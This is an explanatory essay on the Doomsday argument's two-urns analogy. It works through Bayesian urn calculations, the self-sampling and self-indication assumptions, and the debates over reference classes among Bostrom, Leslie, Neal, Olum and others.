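# The two-urns analogy in the Doomsday argument

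## The two urns, and how the calculation is carried over to human births

The Doomsday argument uses probability theory to conclude that a person's birth rank, their position in the order of all human births, should raise their credence (degree of belief) in a smaller total number of humans, past and future. A smaller total usually means an earlier extinction. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter conceived the argument in the early 1980s, and the philosopher John Leslie first set it out in print in 1989. Philosophers and physicists have disputed it ever since. Bostrom (1996) remarked in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* that most people who encounter the argument think it is obviously false but cannot agree on what is wrong with it.

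The Doomsday argument describes a probability shift from larger totals of human births towards smaller ones. The resulting probabilities depend on what someone believed beforehand, and the argument gives no date for humanity's end. Expositions usually begin with an exercise about two urns of numbered balls, which hardly anyone disputes, and then apply the same reasoning to human births, which is the step that causes nearly all the disagreement.

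### The urn calculation

In Bostrom's version, you are given two urns, one holding ten balls and the other a million. The balls in each urn are numbered consecutively from 1. You do not know which urn is which. You draw a ball at random from the left urn, and it is number 7. How confident should you now be that the left urn is the one with ten balls?

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, needs two figures for each hypothesis. The prior is the hypothesis's probability before the evidence comes in. Nothing distinguishes the urns from outside, so each hypothesis starts at 1/2. The likelihood is the probability that the evidence would have if the hypothesis were true. A random draw gives every ball in the urn the same chance, so the likelihood of a 7 is 1/10 if the urn holds ten balls and 1/1,000,000 if it holds a million. To get the posterior,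 the probability after the evidence, you multiply prior by likelihood and divide by the sum of those products over all the hypotheses:

P(small | 7) = (1/2 × 1/10) / (1/2 × 1/10 + 1/2 × 1/1,000,000) = 100,000/100,001 ≈ 99.999%

The same rule is quicker to use in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood on small / likelihood on large)

Here the ratio of likelihoods is the ratio of the totals, 1,000,000/10, or 100,000, so even odds become 100,000 to 1 in favor of the small urn. The same multiplication works for other priors. If you had given the small urn one chance in a hundred, the odds would rise from 1:99 to about 1,010:1, a probability still above 99.9%. If you had given it one chance in a million, they would rise only to about 1:10, and the urn would still probably be the large one.

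Any number from 1 to 10 would shift the probabilities as much as 7 does, because each has the same pair of likelihoods. A number of 11 or more cannot come from the small urn, so drawing one would prove that the urn is the large one. Before you draw, the probability of getting a number no higher than 10 is 0.500005. Such a number would raise the probability of the small urn to 99.999%, and any other number would lower it to zero. The average of those two results, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly the 1/2 you started with.

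A common objection is that any particular number is improbable if the urn is large, so its improbability cannot tell us anything. Bostrom answers that the evidence comes from the difference between the likelihoods on the two hypotheses, not from improbability alone. Balls 7 and 612,404 each have one chance in a million of coming out of the large urn, but ball 612,404 plainly does not favour the small one. You can check this by recording only that the number was 10 or lower. That evidence is certain on the small urn and has a likelihood of 1/100,000 on the large one, so the ratio is still 100,000 and the posterior is the same.

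A low number can favour the small urn only because some other number would have counted against it. The number need not be surprisingly early in the large urn, although the argument's defenders often talk as if it must be. In *Apocalypse not just now*, a review of Leslie's *The End of the World* in the London Review of Books, Greenberg imagined an urn holding either twenty names or forty, with yours coming out twentieth. Twentieth is a typical place among forty, near the middle, yet the result doubles the odds on twenty. The review also describes a case with no shift, in which an urn contains either balls 1 to 100 or any ten of them. If it contains ten, ball 3, like any other, has a one-in-ten chance of being among them and, if it is, a one-in-ten chance of being drawn. The chance of drawing it is therefore 1/100 on both hypotheses, so drawing it is no evidence either way.

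### Leslie's urn and Bostrom's

Carter never published on the Doomsday argument as such, and Leslie (1996) writes in *The end is nigh* that he "kept fairly quiet" about it. Ćirković's annotated bibliography, *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, lists Leslie's 1989 paper as the first to set out the argument in print. Bostrom (2002) gives the same order of events in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*, and adds that Leslie had heard rumours of Carter's discovery from the physicist Frank Tipler. The astrophysicist Richard Gott published an independent version in 1993 that uses no priors.

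Leslie seems to have introduced the urn. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* quotes his admission that he was "working only from rumours" of how Carter ran the argument, and credits him with a version using balls and an urn. Sober (2003), in *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument*, retells Leslie's 1990 version, in which the urn holds either twenty balls or a thousand, rather than ten or a million. One of the balls has your name on it. Someone draws the balls one by one without putting them back, and yours comes out seventh. This favours twenty balls over a thousand. Sober reports no posterior, but the likelihoods are 1/20 and 1/1,000, so the odds on twenty rise fiftyfold, and from an even prior the posterior is about 98%.

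Leslie's urn and Bostrom's represent birth rank differently. In Leslie's, all the balls can be drawn, one after another, and your rank is the position at which your name comes out. In Bostrom's, you draw a single numbered ball, and its number is your rank. The arithmetic is the same because, in an urn of N balls, a given name is equally likely to come out at any of the N positions, just as each of N numbered balls is equally likely to be the one you draw. Leslie's urn is arguably closer to how births happen, since people are born in sequence and nobody picks a single one of them.

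The version with ten and a million balls appears in Bostrom's 1996 paper, where it illustrates reasoning that he credits to Carter and Leslie, and again in his 2002 chapter. Later writers changed the details. Franceschi's *A Third Route to the Doomsday Argument* (2009) adapts Bostrom's example and calls it the "two-urn case", but has only one urn. A coin toss decides whether it holds ten balls or a thousand, and the ball drawn is number 5. *The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds* (2012) also has a single urn, small or large, but keeps 7 as the number drawn. Of these changes, only those that alter the ratio of the totals affect the size of the shift.

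### From balls to births

In the human version of the calculation, each urn stands for a possible history of the human race, from the first person to the last. Each ball is a person, and its number is that person's birth rank. You do not know which history is actual, but you know your approximate birth rank.

In a 2002 chapter, Bostrom compares two hypotheses, that 200 billion humans will ever have lived and that 200 trillion will. The prior now has to come from ordinary evidence about dangers to the species, such as germ warfare and asteroid impacts, without considering birth rank. Bostrom supposes that this evidence gives the smaller total a probability of 5% and the larger 95%, and he puts the birth rank of people alive at the start of the twenty-first century at about 60 billion.

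If the likelihood of having a particular rank is one divided by the total, that likelihood is 1,000 times higher with a total of 200 billion than with 200 trillion. The prior odds on the smaller total are 5:95, or 1:19. Multiplying by 1,000 gives odds of 1,000:19, which is a probability of 1,000/1,019, or about 98%. The probability of the smaller total has risen from 5% to about 98%, although the person doing the calculation has learned nothing new about asteroids or germs.

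| | Two-urn case | Human births |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller total | 10 balls | 200 billion people |
| Larger total | 1,000,000 balls | 200 trillion people |
| Evidence | Ball number 7 | Birth rank of about 60 billion |
| Prior for the smaller total | 50% | 5% |
| Likelihood on the smaller total | 1/10 | 1/200 billion |
| Likelihood on the larger total | 1/1,000,000 | 1/200 trillion |
| Ratio of likelihoods | 100,000 | 1,000 |
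| Posterior for the smaller total | 99.999% | 98% |

Sixty billion is a low figure; a current estimate of the number of humans born so far is about 117 billion. Using that estimate in the example doesn't change the posterior, because 117 billion is still below the smaller total of 200 billion. Both likelihoods stay the same, as they would if ball 9 were drawn instead of ball 7. But the number of births still to come if the smaller total is right drops from 140 billion to 83 billion. The estimate would also matter if it exceeded one of the totals being compared. Bostrom's 1996 paper and Franceschi both use 100 billion as their smaller total. A rank of 117 billion rules out that hypothesis, just as ball 11 rules out the small urn, so anyone reusing their examples today needs a larger number.

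Using only two totals is a simplification. With more, the rule is to divide the prior of each total N by N, discard every total smaller than your birth rank, and rescale the results so that they add up to one. If the totals are 200 billion, 2 trillion and 200 trillion, each with a prior of one third, the posteriors are roughly 91%, 9% and 0.1%. Whatever the prior, the smaller of any two totals that remain possible becomes more probable relative to the larger.

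The size of the shift towards the smaller total is less certain than the urn figures suggest. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* argues that the urn version is an extreme case of the method in Carter's published work, where the rival hypotheses are general theories. In the paper's reconstruction, these theories concern what fraction of human-like species die out early. With totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion births and an even prior, the urn calculation gives early extinction a probability of 99.9%. If every value of that fraction is instead equally probable at the start, early extinction still has a prior probability of 50%, but the reconstructed argument raises it only to about 86%. This favours the smaller total but leaves a good deal of doubt.

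### Where the likelihood of a rank comes from

The human calculation assumes that, if N people will ever live, your probability of having any particular birth rank among them is 1/N. Arithmetic does not support this premise. In the two-urn case, it is justified by the physical procedure, because someone draws a ball without looking and each ball in the urn has the same chance of being drawn. Critics of the argument have stressed that no such procedure selected you from human history.

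Bostrom writes in the 2002 chapter, "The calculation is not the argument." The argument is whatever justifies the likelihoods, and for this Bostrom uses the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which says that you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the actual observers in a group called your reference class. If that group is all N humans who will ever live, SSA gives each birth rank a likelihood of 1/N, and the urn calculation applies unchanged. Sober attributes essentially the same premise to Leslie and shows that it is enough by itself to favour an earlier end over a later one, whatever the pattern of past population growth.

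Some people who reason about such cases add the self-indication assumption (SIA) to SSA. SIA is the rule that your existence favours hypotheses with more observers, in proportion to their number. Applied alongside SSA, it exactly cancels the probability shift. Leslie's urn implicitly excludes SIA, because one of the balls has your name on it however many balls there are.

In Bostrom's chapter, a Mr Simpson faces the two urns and rejects the 1/N premise. He draws ball 7 and says the odds are still fifty-fifty. He accepts Bayes' theorem and the even prior, but denies that ball 7 was any more likely to come from the small urn. A good reply is to ask what probability he would have given to a 7 after drawing the ball but before looking at it, if he had known that the urn held ten balls. If he answers one in ten, he has conceded the likelihood, and the posterior follows. A doubter about births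 can likewise say that a rank of 60 billion is equally probable whether the total is 200 billion or 200 trillion. Defenders of the argument would like to ask that person the same question, but it requires a time when the person did not know their rank.

### The amnesia chamber

Bostrom's 1996 paper supports carrying the urn calculation over to human births with a thought experiment from Leslie's book. You are in an isolation chamber and do not know your birth rank. As far as you can tell, FEW (few people will ever have lived) and MANY (many will have) are equally probable. You then learn your rank. If it is higher than the total in FEW, MANY is certainly true. Bostrom concludes that a rank low enough to fit both hypotheses must raise the probability of FEW. Otherwise, you would expect that learning your rank could lower your confidence in FEW but never raise it, and a bookmaker could sell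 you a set of bets that guaranteed you a loss.

The reasoning takes two lines. Call a rank "early" if it fits both hypotheses and "late" if it fits only MANY. Then

P(FEW) = P(FEW | early) × P(early) + P(FEW | late) × P(late)

The last product is zero, because FEW is false if the rank is late. So P(FEW | early) equals P(FEW) divided by P(early), which is larger than P(FEW) as long as a late rank was possible.

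This result holds without the 1/N premise, but it is weaker than the Doomsday argument needs because it establishes only the direction of the shift, not its size. With totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion, SSA makes P(early) equal to 0.5005, and FEW rises from 50% to 99.9%. Someone could oddly but consistently think that they had a 90% chance of being early even if MANY were true. They would put P(early) at 0.95, and for them FEW would rise only to about 53%. The case for SSA is strongest inside the chamber, because if you know nothing about your place in the order, it is hard to say why one place should be more probable than another. A believer in SIA would object earlier, to the even odds at the start of the experiment.

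Real people have never been in the chamber and have always known roughly when they live. In 1996 Bostrom thought that this made no essential difference. He argued that what matters is whether you have taken a piece of evidence fully into account, and that before hearing of the Doomsday argument you presumably had not seen that your birth rank bears on the survival of the species.

By 2002 Bostrom was more guarded. In the later chapter he accepts the method for Simpson, who could easily have held the ball for a minute before looking at it. For births, the doomsayer has to describe a situation in which you have all your actual evidence about the risks to humanity but no indication of your birth rank. Bostrom found it unclear whether anyone can conceive of such a situation. This is difficult because much of what a person knows about nuclear weapons or germ warfare also indicates roughly when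 they are living.

The chapter considers and rejects one candidate. Suppose that Simpson does not know whether humans are the only intelligent species or one of a million similar ones. In the second case he has no idea of his rank among all observers. But he still knows that he is about the 60 billionth human, so he can be uncertain about where the human species falls among the others without being uncertain about his place within it. When he later learns that humans are alone, his rank has the same likelihood on every human total he was considering, so his probabilities for those totals do not shift. Bostrom concluded that until someone finds a better candidate, people whose intuitions do not already favour the 1/N likelihoods may decline to adopt them.

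## Whether being born is like a random draw, and from which group

The simplest reason for rejecting the 1/N likelihoods is that birth is not a random draw. Chance decides which ball comes out of an urn, whereas your birth rank follows from when you were born. William Eckhardt raised this objection in the 1990s, and George Sowers and Elliott Sober took it up in the early 2000s. Franceschi describes Eckhardt's alternative to the urn, a machine that dispenses numbered tokens in order, one a minute, and stops after either 50 or 100 tokens. Token 7 comes out in the seventh minute in both cases, so seeing it is no evidence about the total.

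Leslie replied that urns are useful models even where nobody draws anything. You can work out how unlucky it would be for an arrow to hit you on a small island by imagining an urn with one slip of paper for each square foot of the island. Sober accepts the example, but only because the urn represents a real process, in which an archer either aims or shoots at random. No process assigns people at random to times in human history.

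Sober also thinks the sampling premise leads to a false prediction. If it held for organisations, then among equally old ones that still exist, those you joined first should tend to fold first. He joined the American Numismatic Association as a child and the American Philosophical Association much later, and sees no reason to expect the Numismatic Association to fold first. But he collected no data on this, and a defender can reply that the premise was never meant to describe a pattern in the world.

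Greenberg's review in the London Review of Books restates the objection using an urn. Suppose that balls 11 to 100 are heavier than the rest and always sink out of reach. Ball 3 then has one chance in ten of being drawn whether the urn holds ten balls or a hundred, so drawing it doesn't change the probability of either. People not yet born are similarly out of reach. Franceschi gives equal weight to the ordinary urn and to one that receives its extra balls only after the draw. He then divides each case according to whether a more advanced subspecies succeeds ours. Only one of the four resulting cases is frightening, so he gives it a probability of 1/4, but that figure comes from the equal weights, not from evidence about humanity.

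### Counting balls until the boss returns

In Sowers's best-known example, which Bostrom quotes and tries to answer in *Beyond the Doomsday Argument*, your boss wants to know whether an urn holds ten balls or a million. You take the balls out one at a time, counting as you go, and have reached seven when the boss comes back. You can report only that the urn held at least seven balls. That is certain on both hypotheses, so their probabilities don't change. Sowers holds that our birth ranks likewise show only that at least that many people will ever live.

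Bostrom objects that "my rank is 7" gives more information than "there are at least seven people", which is equally true for the third person. He is right, but Sowers's conclusion about his own urn still holds. If the boss's return has nothing to do with the contents of the urn, he is as likely to return between the seventh and eighth balls when the urn holds ten balls as when it holds a million, so a count of exactly seven doesn't favor either number.

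Bostrom also notes that with ten balls, the count ends at ten however long the boss stays away, so ten is an unusually probable result. If births worked the same way, you should give a high probability to being the last human ever born. Bostrom avoids this by stipulating that every count up to the total is equally likely. The stipulation brings back the probability shift, but it is the same assumption as the 1/N premise.

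Being born could be like a random draw even though births come in order. Franceschi imagines a device that picks a ball at random and then ejects balls 1, 2, 3 and so on until it reaches the one it picked. If it stops at 5, the probability that the urn is the small one rises by as much as in the two-urn case. The analogy therefore depends on whether something random fixed the stopping point. In a 2002 draft of his paper, Franceschi conceded that we have no evidence that any such selection took place before the first human was born.

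Bostrom's main reply is that the argument doesn't require people to have been placed in history at random. The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) is a rule for assigning credence. If a fraction p of your reference class has some property, and you know nothing more that bears on whether you have it, your credence that you have it should be p. For example, if 30% of people carry a stretch of DNA with no noticeable effects, your credence that you carry it should be 30%, even though nobody picked you at random from the population.

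This removes the need for a mechanism, but the defender must still show that the rule applies to birth ranks. Bostrom tests it on a machine that tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the machine creates one person in each of ten numbered cells; if it lands heads, it does so in each of a hundred. Nobody knows their cell number until noon. Under SSA, the morning probability of being in cell 7 is 1/10 on tails and 1/100 on heads, so someone who learns at noon that they are in cell 7 should raise their credence in tails from 1/2 to 10/11. In a second version, the machine creates the people one a day, and each dies before the next appears. By the time anyone can be in cell 7, nobody can be in cell 4, which is the feature Sowers objected to. But the occupants know neither the day nor their cell number, so they cannot use the connection between the two, and Bostrom sees no reason to treat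 the two versions differently.

That seems right about the order. But in both versions people spend a morning not knowing where they are, and nobody has ever gone through a similar period of not knowing their birth rank.

### What it takes to correct Mr Simpson

Mr Simpson draws ball 7 and still thinks the two urns are equally likely. Asking him what he would have thought before he looked at the ball can change his mind. *The Doomsday Argument* allows two reasons for disregarding your own answer to such a question. One is that you would have been irrational at the time, for instance because somebody had drugged you. The other is that the imagined situation differs from the real one in a way that matters. Suppose Simpson knows that if there is any delay before he looks, the experimenters have rigged the draw to produce a 6 or a 7. Then what he would have thought during a delay doesn't tell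 him what to think when there is none.

In the ordinary case he has neither excuse, because just before looking he would have been sane and would have known everything he knows now except the number.

Other states of ignorance are harder to pin down. Someone who does not know whether there have ever been clouds might never have been outdoors, or might take the white things overhead for cotton candy, and what else they believed would depend on which. To correct a sceptic about the Doomsday argument as one corrects Simpson, you would have to describe a situation that meets three conditions:

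1. The sceptic does not know their birth rank in it.
2. The sceptic now agrees that the argument's probabilities would be the rational ones to hold in it. These include both the ordinary estimates of risk and the 1/N likelihoods.
3. If you add the birth rank to what the sceptic would know in it, you get what the sceptic actually knows, apart from irrelevant details.

The amnesia chamber meets the first condition but may fail the third, since erasing your knowledge of your place in history could also erase some of your evidence about risk. The scenario of a million intelligent species fails the second, because Simpson still knows his place among humans. Bostrom knew of no scenario that met all three. Even one that did might not convince a sceptic, who could see where it led and take back their earlier judgment about it.

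### Leslie's coloured balls

Someone who accepts SSA still has to say which group they are a sample from. Leslie thought this choice was largely up to the person asking. Suppose the balls in the urn have different colours and you want to know how many are red. The boundary between red and pink or orange is unclear, but you can set it where you like, classify the ball you drew, and calculate as before. If you move the boundary, you are answering a different question. Similarly, Leslie thought you could count three-armed or godlike descendants as human, or leave them out if you were interested in people like us.

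Choosing a reference class is less like deciding which balls count as red than it seems, because the reference class corresponds to all the balls in the urn. Changing it changes the group you are supposed to be a random sample from, whereas changing the definition of red leaves the balls in the urn the same.

*The Doomsday Argument* tests Leslie's permission on some awkward classes. One is everyone born on the day you were born or later. You are among the first members of that class, so by the argument you should expect humanity to end very soon. Leslie replied, crediting Carter, that the priors should be adjusted. Before you were born, the probability that humanity would end in the week of your birth was tiny, and a prior that small keeps the conclusion from being alarming.

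That answer fails when two classes come to an end together. Suppose you are sure that people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA will last exactly as long as humanity, and you think there is a 25% probability that both will end before 2100. There is only one event and one prior, so there is nothing to adjust. Suppose also, using invented figures, that a later end would multiply the total number of humans by ten and the total number of people who know about the discovery by a hundred. Sampling from humans raises the 25% to about 77%, but sampling from those who know about the discovery raises it to about 97%, and nobody can hold both probabilities for the same event.

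A person with haemophilia may seem more justified in using the argument to estimate how many haemophiliacs there will ever be. Bostrom thinks this is only because we assume that haemophiliacs will remain a steady fraction of humanity. If gene therapy might eliminate the condition, the same reasoning implausibly gives haemophiliacs a special reason to expect the therapy to succeed, merely because success would make them less early among all haemophiliacs.

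Leslie also suggested that the choice of group matters little, because the argument is a useful warning even about the next few centuries. He thought it unlikely that human thought would be transferred in that time to machines that people would call human. Bostrom replied in 2002 that many who had studied the question expected human-level machines before 2050. Even if Leslie was right about the next few centuries, that would not show that the argument is free of the difficulty.

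### Neal's way of doing without a class

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, argues that the Doomsday argument must be wrong because it depends on the choice of reference class. If sufficiently clever apes count, the argument makes our chances of colonising the galaxy depend on research into whether apes can learn language. If people with computers in their brains do not count, and only such people would colonise the galaxy, the argument may not lower the chances of colonisation at all. Neal thinks the choice of class reflects an ethical judgement, if anything, and that such a judgement should not alter our beliefs about the facts.

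His alternative is to use everything you know, including all your memories, but only as evidence that someone with those memories exists, leaving out the fact that this person is you. The probability that the person with your birth rank has exactly your memories is tiny, but it is the same for every total number of people large enough to include that rank. Your rank therefore rules out smaller totals but doesn't change the relative probabilities of the rest, and you don't need to choose a reference class.

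Neal also runs the argument backwards. Suppose an asteroid is about to kill everyone. You do not know your birth rank, but you know you are among the last seven billion people to die. By the Doomsday argument's logic, this favours the hypothesis that fewer people lived in the past. If you are alone on South Georgia, on the far side of the world from the impact, you will be the last to die, and Neal says you should start to wonder whether the population statistics were faked.

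### Does a wide enough class do no harm?

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, defend the 1/N factor against Neal. They accept his calculation of the probability that someone with the memories of their imaginary reasoner, Alice, exists. They then multiply it by the probability that Alice is the one selected from the class. If Alice has birth rank k, and ε is the small probability that the person at that rank has her other characteristics, the likelihood of a total N is

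ε × 1/N if N is at least k, and 0 otherwise.

Neal uses the same likelihood but without the factor of 1/N. Brewer and colleagues, like Bostrom, treat the selection as a metaphor. They imagine a professor who is writing a program to analyse its user's memories and cannot predict which of the N observers the user will be.

They accept the death-rank inference as correct and deny that it is alarming, because we know far more about past populations than about future ones. This reply is fair, since halving the past total only doubles its likelihood, and a factor of two is small compared with the evidence from censuses and archaeology. Neal describes a harder case, in which the other evidence is weak. The hundred or so inhabitants of the highest village in the world have heard vague reports that there are either a few million people or a few billion. On this logic, living so near the top should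 make them favour the smaller figure by a factor of a thousand. Brewer and colleagues say of similar cases that any statistical method misleads people whose data happen to be unusual. That is true, but if humanity lasts a long time, everyone alive today is among those people.

On the choice of class, they claim that it makes no difference to any substantive conclusion provided the class is large enough for the question. They illustrate this with *Homo sapiens* and the wider genus *Homo*, which also includes extinct species such as *Homo erectus*. If N_S is the total for the species and N_H the total for the genus, then

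1/N_H = (N_S/N_H) × 1/N_S

Selecting Alice from the genus instead of the species multiplies the likelihood by the species' share of the genus. If that share is fixed, the factor is constant and doesn't affect the result, so a Doomsday argument Alice runs for the species will agree with one she runs for the genus.

Brewer and colleagues also remark that a wider class gives a higher birth rank, and so a more optimistic forecast for that class. But every other species of *Homo* is extinct, so unless a new one appears, forecasts for the genus and for *Homo sapiens* are about the same future births, and they conflict if they differ.

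The choice of group changes the posterior even when the prior and the question about humanity stay the same. In the earlier example, humans total either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and the smaller total has a prior of 5%. Sampling from *Homo sapiens* raises that to 98%. If the other species of *Homo* had 200 billion members, a figure chosen purely for illustration, sampling from the genus would mean comparing 400 billion with 200.2 trillion. That would halve the ratio of likelihoods to about 500 and give a posterior of 96%. If the class included 20 trillion other creatures, the ratio would drop to about 11 and the posterior to 36%.

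The species' share of the genus is not fixed here, because every further human birth increases it. Bostrom calls members whose number is the same on every hypothesis, like those of the extinct species, "outsiders", and adding them to the reference class weakens the shift. Brewer and colleagues acknowledge that unknown quantities will often depend on one another, and they leave a formal theory of reference classes to later work. As it stands, their claim does not cover the question most people bring to the Doomsday argument.

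### Sampling moments instead of people

Bostrom accepts that the answer depends on the reference class and builds his own solution on that fact. In *Observation Selection Theory*, a later chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, he replaces SSA with a rule about observer-moments, which are brief stretches of an observer's life. Under this rule, you should reason as if your present moment were a random sample from all the observer-moments in its reference class. His example is a man with severe amnesia, the only observer who ever exists, who spends two hours in one room and then an hour in another. SSA doesn't help him work out which room he is in, because there is only one person to sample. Under the new rule, he should at any moment give a probability of 2/3 to being in the first room.

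The new rule changes the answer for the numbered cells. At noon, the person in cell 7 learns the number and loses the information that they don't currently know it. Bostrom argues that moments before and after this change are different enough to belong to different classes. Suppose one class contains only the afternoon moments of people who have found themselves in cells 1 to 10. A tenth of that class is in cell 7 whether the coin landed heads or tails, so the number is no evidence about the coin and the person's credence in tails stays at 1/2. If all the moments go into one class, it is 10/11 again.

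Bostrom thinks that a reasonable person could do either. An acceptable class must leave room for ordinary scientific reasoning, but he doubts that rationality requires one class in particular. He compares this freedom to the latitude people already have in choosing priors, a comparison Neal rejects. People alive now differ from those who may live in the distant future at least as much as the occupants of the cells differ before and after noon. Someone who puts the two groups in separate classes can learn their birth rank without changing their estimate of humanity's prospects. Bostrom therefore judges the Doomsday argument inconclusive, because it may persuade those who put all observer-moments in a single class, but nobody else has a compelling reason to do the same.

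## Whether existing at all is evidence that many people will exist

One of the main replies to the Doomsday argument accepts the 1/N likelihoods but disputes the starting odds. You can see how this works by pooling the balls from both urns, 1,000,010 in all, and drawing one. Before you read its number, the probability that it came from the large urn is 1,000,000/1,000,010, or 99.999%. If you then see that it is number 7, the odds become even, because each urn contributed one ball with that number and you were equally likely to draw either.

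Drawing the 7 from the pool multiplies the odds on the small urn by 100,000, just as in the original draw, but the odds now start at 1 to 100,000 instead of 1 to 1. They start lower because every ball in the pool is equally likely to be drawn, so an urn's chance of supplying the ball is proportional to the number of balls it held, whereas in the original draw both urns had the same chance however full they were.

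SIA treats your existence like a draw from the pool. You multiply the prior of each total N by N because you exist, then divide it by N because of your birth rank:

posterior ∝ prior × N × 1/N = prior, for every N at least as large as your rank

In the earlier example, the prior odds on 200 billion humans against 200 trillion were 1:19. Your existence lowers them to 1:19,000, a probability of about 0.005%, and your birth rank brings them back to 1:19, or 5%. Together, the two steps rule out totals smaller than your birth rank and change nothing else, as in Neal's method. Bostrom warned in 1996 that you must take both steps or neither, and compared stopping after the first to stopping halfway across a street.

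In *The Doomsday Argument*, the annotated list of papers on his website, Bostrom credits this reply to the philosopher Dennis Dieks, who published it in 1992 without showing that the cancellation is exact. Tomas Kopf, Pavel Krtous and Don Page supplied the calculation showing this in 1994, and Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock defended a similar view in 1999. The physicist Ken Olum then tried to answer the objections to SIA itself. Dieks, however, has strong reservations about SIA, according to Ćirković in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, and prefers to say that knowing when you live changes your priors. Ćirković thinks that this amounts to SIA.

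### Two urns, but only one human history

Nobody disputes the pooled draw, because both urns exist. In a 1997 email titled *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom explained that the argument would fail if a short-lived and a long-lived human race both existed. You would probably belong to the long-lived one, since most people would, and finding yourself early in your race would only cancel that advantage. But there is only one human race, and its total size is unknown. If the smaller total is correct, the extra people in the larger one never exist anywhere. Bostrom admitted that this distinction might sound like hair-splitting, but he thought the argument depended on it.

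*The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum, 2000) gives an example from physics in which leaving out the factor of N is plainly a mistake. The age of a radioactive nucleus has no bearing on how much longer it will last. But if you found a nucleus in your laboratory, worked out its age and applied the Doomsday argument's reasoning, you would shorten your estimate of its total lifetime, because any particular age is more probable in a short life than in a long one. This reasoning ignores the fact that long-lived nuclei are more likely to be around for you to find. A defender of the argument can accept all this, because the laboratory is another pool, in which the long-lived and short-lived nuclei are equally real.

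The dispute is about whether you may count merely possible people the way you count the balls in the pool. Bostrom's 1996 paper describes a procedure that would justify doing so. Someone fills an urn with a slip of paper for each possible observer, draws one, and sends somebody to find out whether that observer exists. If the observer does exist, that is evidence that many observers exist. Bostrom objected that nobody selected you in this way, and that you became the subject of the inquiry only because you already existed to make it.

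Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, uses a similar procedure to support SIA. If you thought of one possible blueberry at random and then learned that it was real, you would have evidence that there are many blueberries. Adelstein thinks that learning that you exist is similar, because you would notice it wherever in the world you existed. Both authors are right about the procedure, but they disagree about whether you can treat yourself as chosen before it is settled whether you exist, and neither example shows which of them is right.

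### God's coin toss

Olum works through the disagreement using a thought experiment that Leslie and Bostrom had also discussed. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You are one of these people and know the arrangement, but you can't see anyone else. You then learn that your room is one of the first ten.

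Under SSA alone, you start with even odds on heads and tails. You are certain to be in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but have only a 1/100 chance of being in one if it landed tails, so learning that you are in one raises the odds on heads to 100 to 1. If you add SIA, your existence first makes tails a hundred times more probable than heads, and learning your room number then brings the odds back to even.

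| | Probability of heads before you know your room | Probability of heads once you know it is in the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| SSA alone | 50% | 99% |
| SSA with SIA | 1% | 50% |

If God had created both groups, everyone would accept the equivalent of the lower row. You would think you were probably in the larger group until you saw your room number, and then think you were equally likely to be in either.

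Olum then supposes that the experimenter selects people from a large number of volunteers, each waiting alone, instead of creating them. In one version, she picks ten or a thousand at random. Being picked is strong evidence of tails, and a low room number then brings the odds back to even. In the other version, she has promised to include you whichever way the coin lands. Being included is then no evidence about the coin, and a low room number makes heads 99% probable.

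Both calculations are correct, but Olum argues that creation resembles the random version. Everybody God creates is in the same position, whereas the experimenter can't promise all thousand people a place if only ten will take part on heads. If you reason as if she had promised you a place, you are assuming that God had to create you in particular. Leslie and Bostrom can reply that creation resembles neither version, because no volunteers are waiting to be created and nobody can find that they have been left out.

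Olum has two further complaints about using SSA alone. The first concerns a coin toss that produces ten billion people on tails and a smaller, known number on heads. Before anyone sees a room number, the probability of heads under SSA is 1/2 even if heads would produce only one person, but zero if it would produce nobody. With SIA, the probability falls smoothly as the number does. The second concerns a coin toss that produces ten humans on heads, and the same ten plus 990 chimpanzees on tails. With SSA alone, a human in one of the first ten rooms should be 99% confident of heads if chimpanzees belong in the reference class, but only 50% confident if they don't. With SIA, the answer is 50% either way, which is a real advantage because the choice of class causes so much trouble for SSA.

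The sudden drop is easier to defend. If your existence shows only that the number of observers is not zero, a jump between one and none is what you should expect. Brewer and colleagues reach this view of existence in their 2026 paper, while keeping the 1/N factor for birth rank. They imagine a universe with N sites suitable for life, at each of which observers arise with probability p. The likelihood of Alice's existing and being the one selected is then proportional to

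1 − (1 − p)^N

which is the probability that at least one site produces observers. With a million sites, her existence counts heavily against values of p far below one in a million, but hardly discriminates among values well above that. Neal's method gives a likelihood roughly proportional to p itself. With priors spread evenly over many orders of magnitude, Alice would conclude from her existence alone, with 99.9% probability, that life arises on more than one suitable site in a thousand. Brewer and colleagues consider this far too much to learn from existing.

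### The four buildings

Bostrom's 1996 paper contains a version that people could carry out. An experimenter anaesthetises 303 volunteers and distributes them at random among four buildings with a hundred floors each. Three buildings get one person on every floor. The fourth gets one person on each of its first three floors only. The experimenter then rolls a four-sided die to select a building and wakes everyone in it.

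Suppose an outside observer picks a name at random from the residents of the selected building, and this person is on the second floor. The prior odds on a full building are 3:1. The chance of picking someone on the second floor is 1/100 in a full building and 1/3 in the other, so the odds on a full building become 3 × 3/100, or 9:100, a probability of about 8%.

Now suppose that you are one of the volunteers and you wake up. You were much more likely to be woken if the die selected a full building, so before you know your floor, the probability that you are in one is 300/303, or 99%. You look out of a window and see that you are on the second floor. Each building has one person there, and three of the four buildings are full, so the probability falls to 75%, the figure you would have given before the experiment. Someone who used the outsider's 8% would lose money. They would happily accept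 $100 if the building had three people in exchange for paying $1,000 if it had a hundred. If everyone on the first three floors took that bet, the experimenter would make an average of $8,700 over four runs. (The paper gives this profit but states the two payoffs the wrong way round.)

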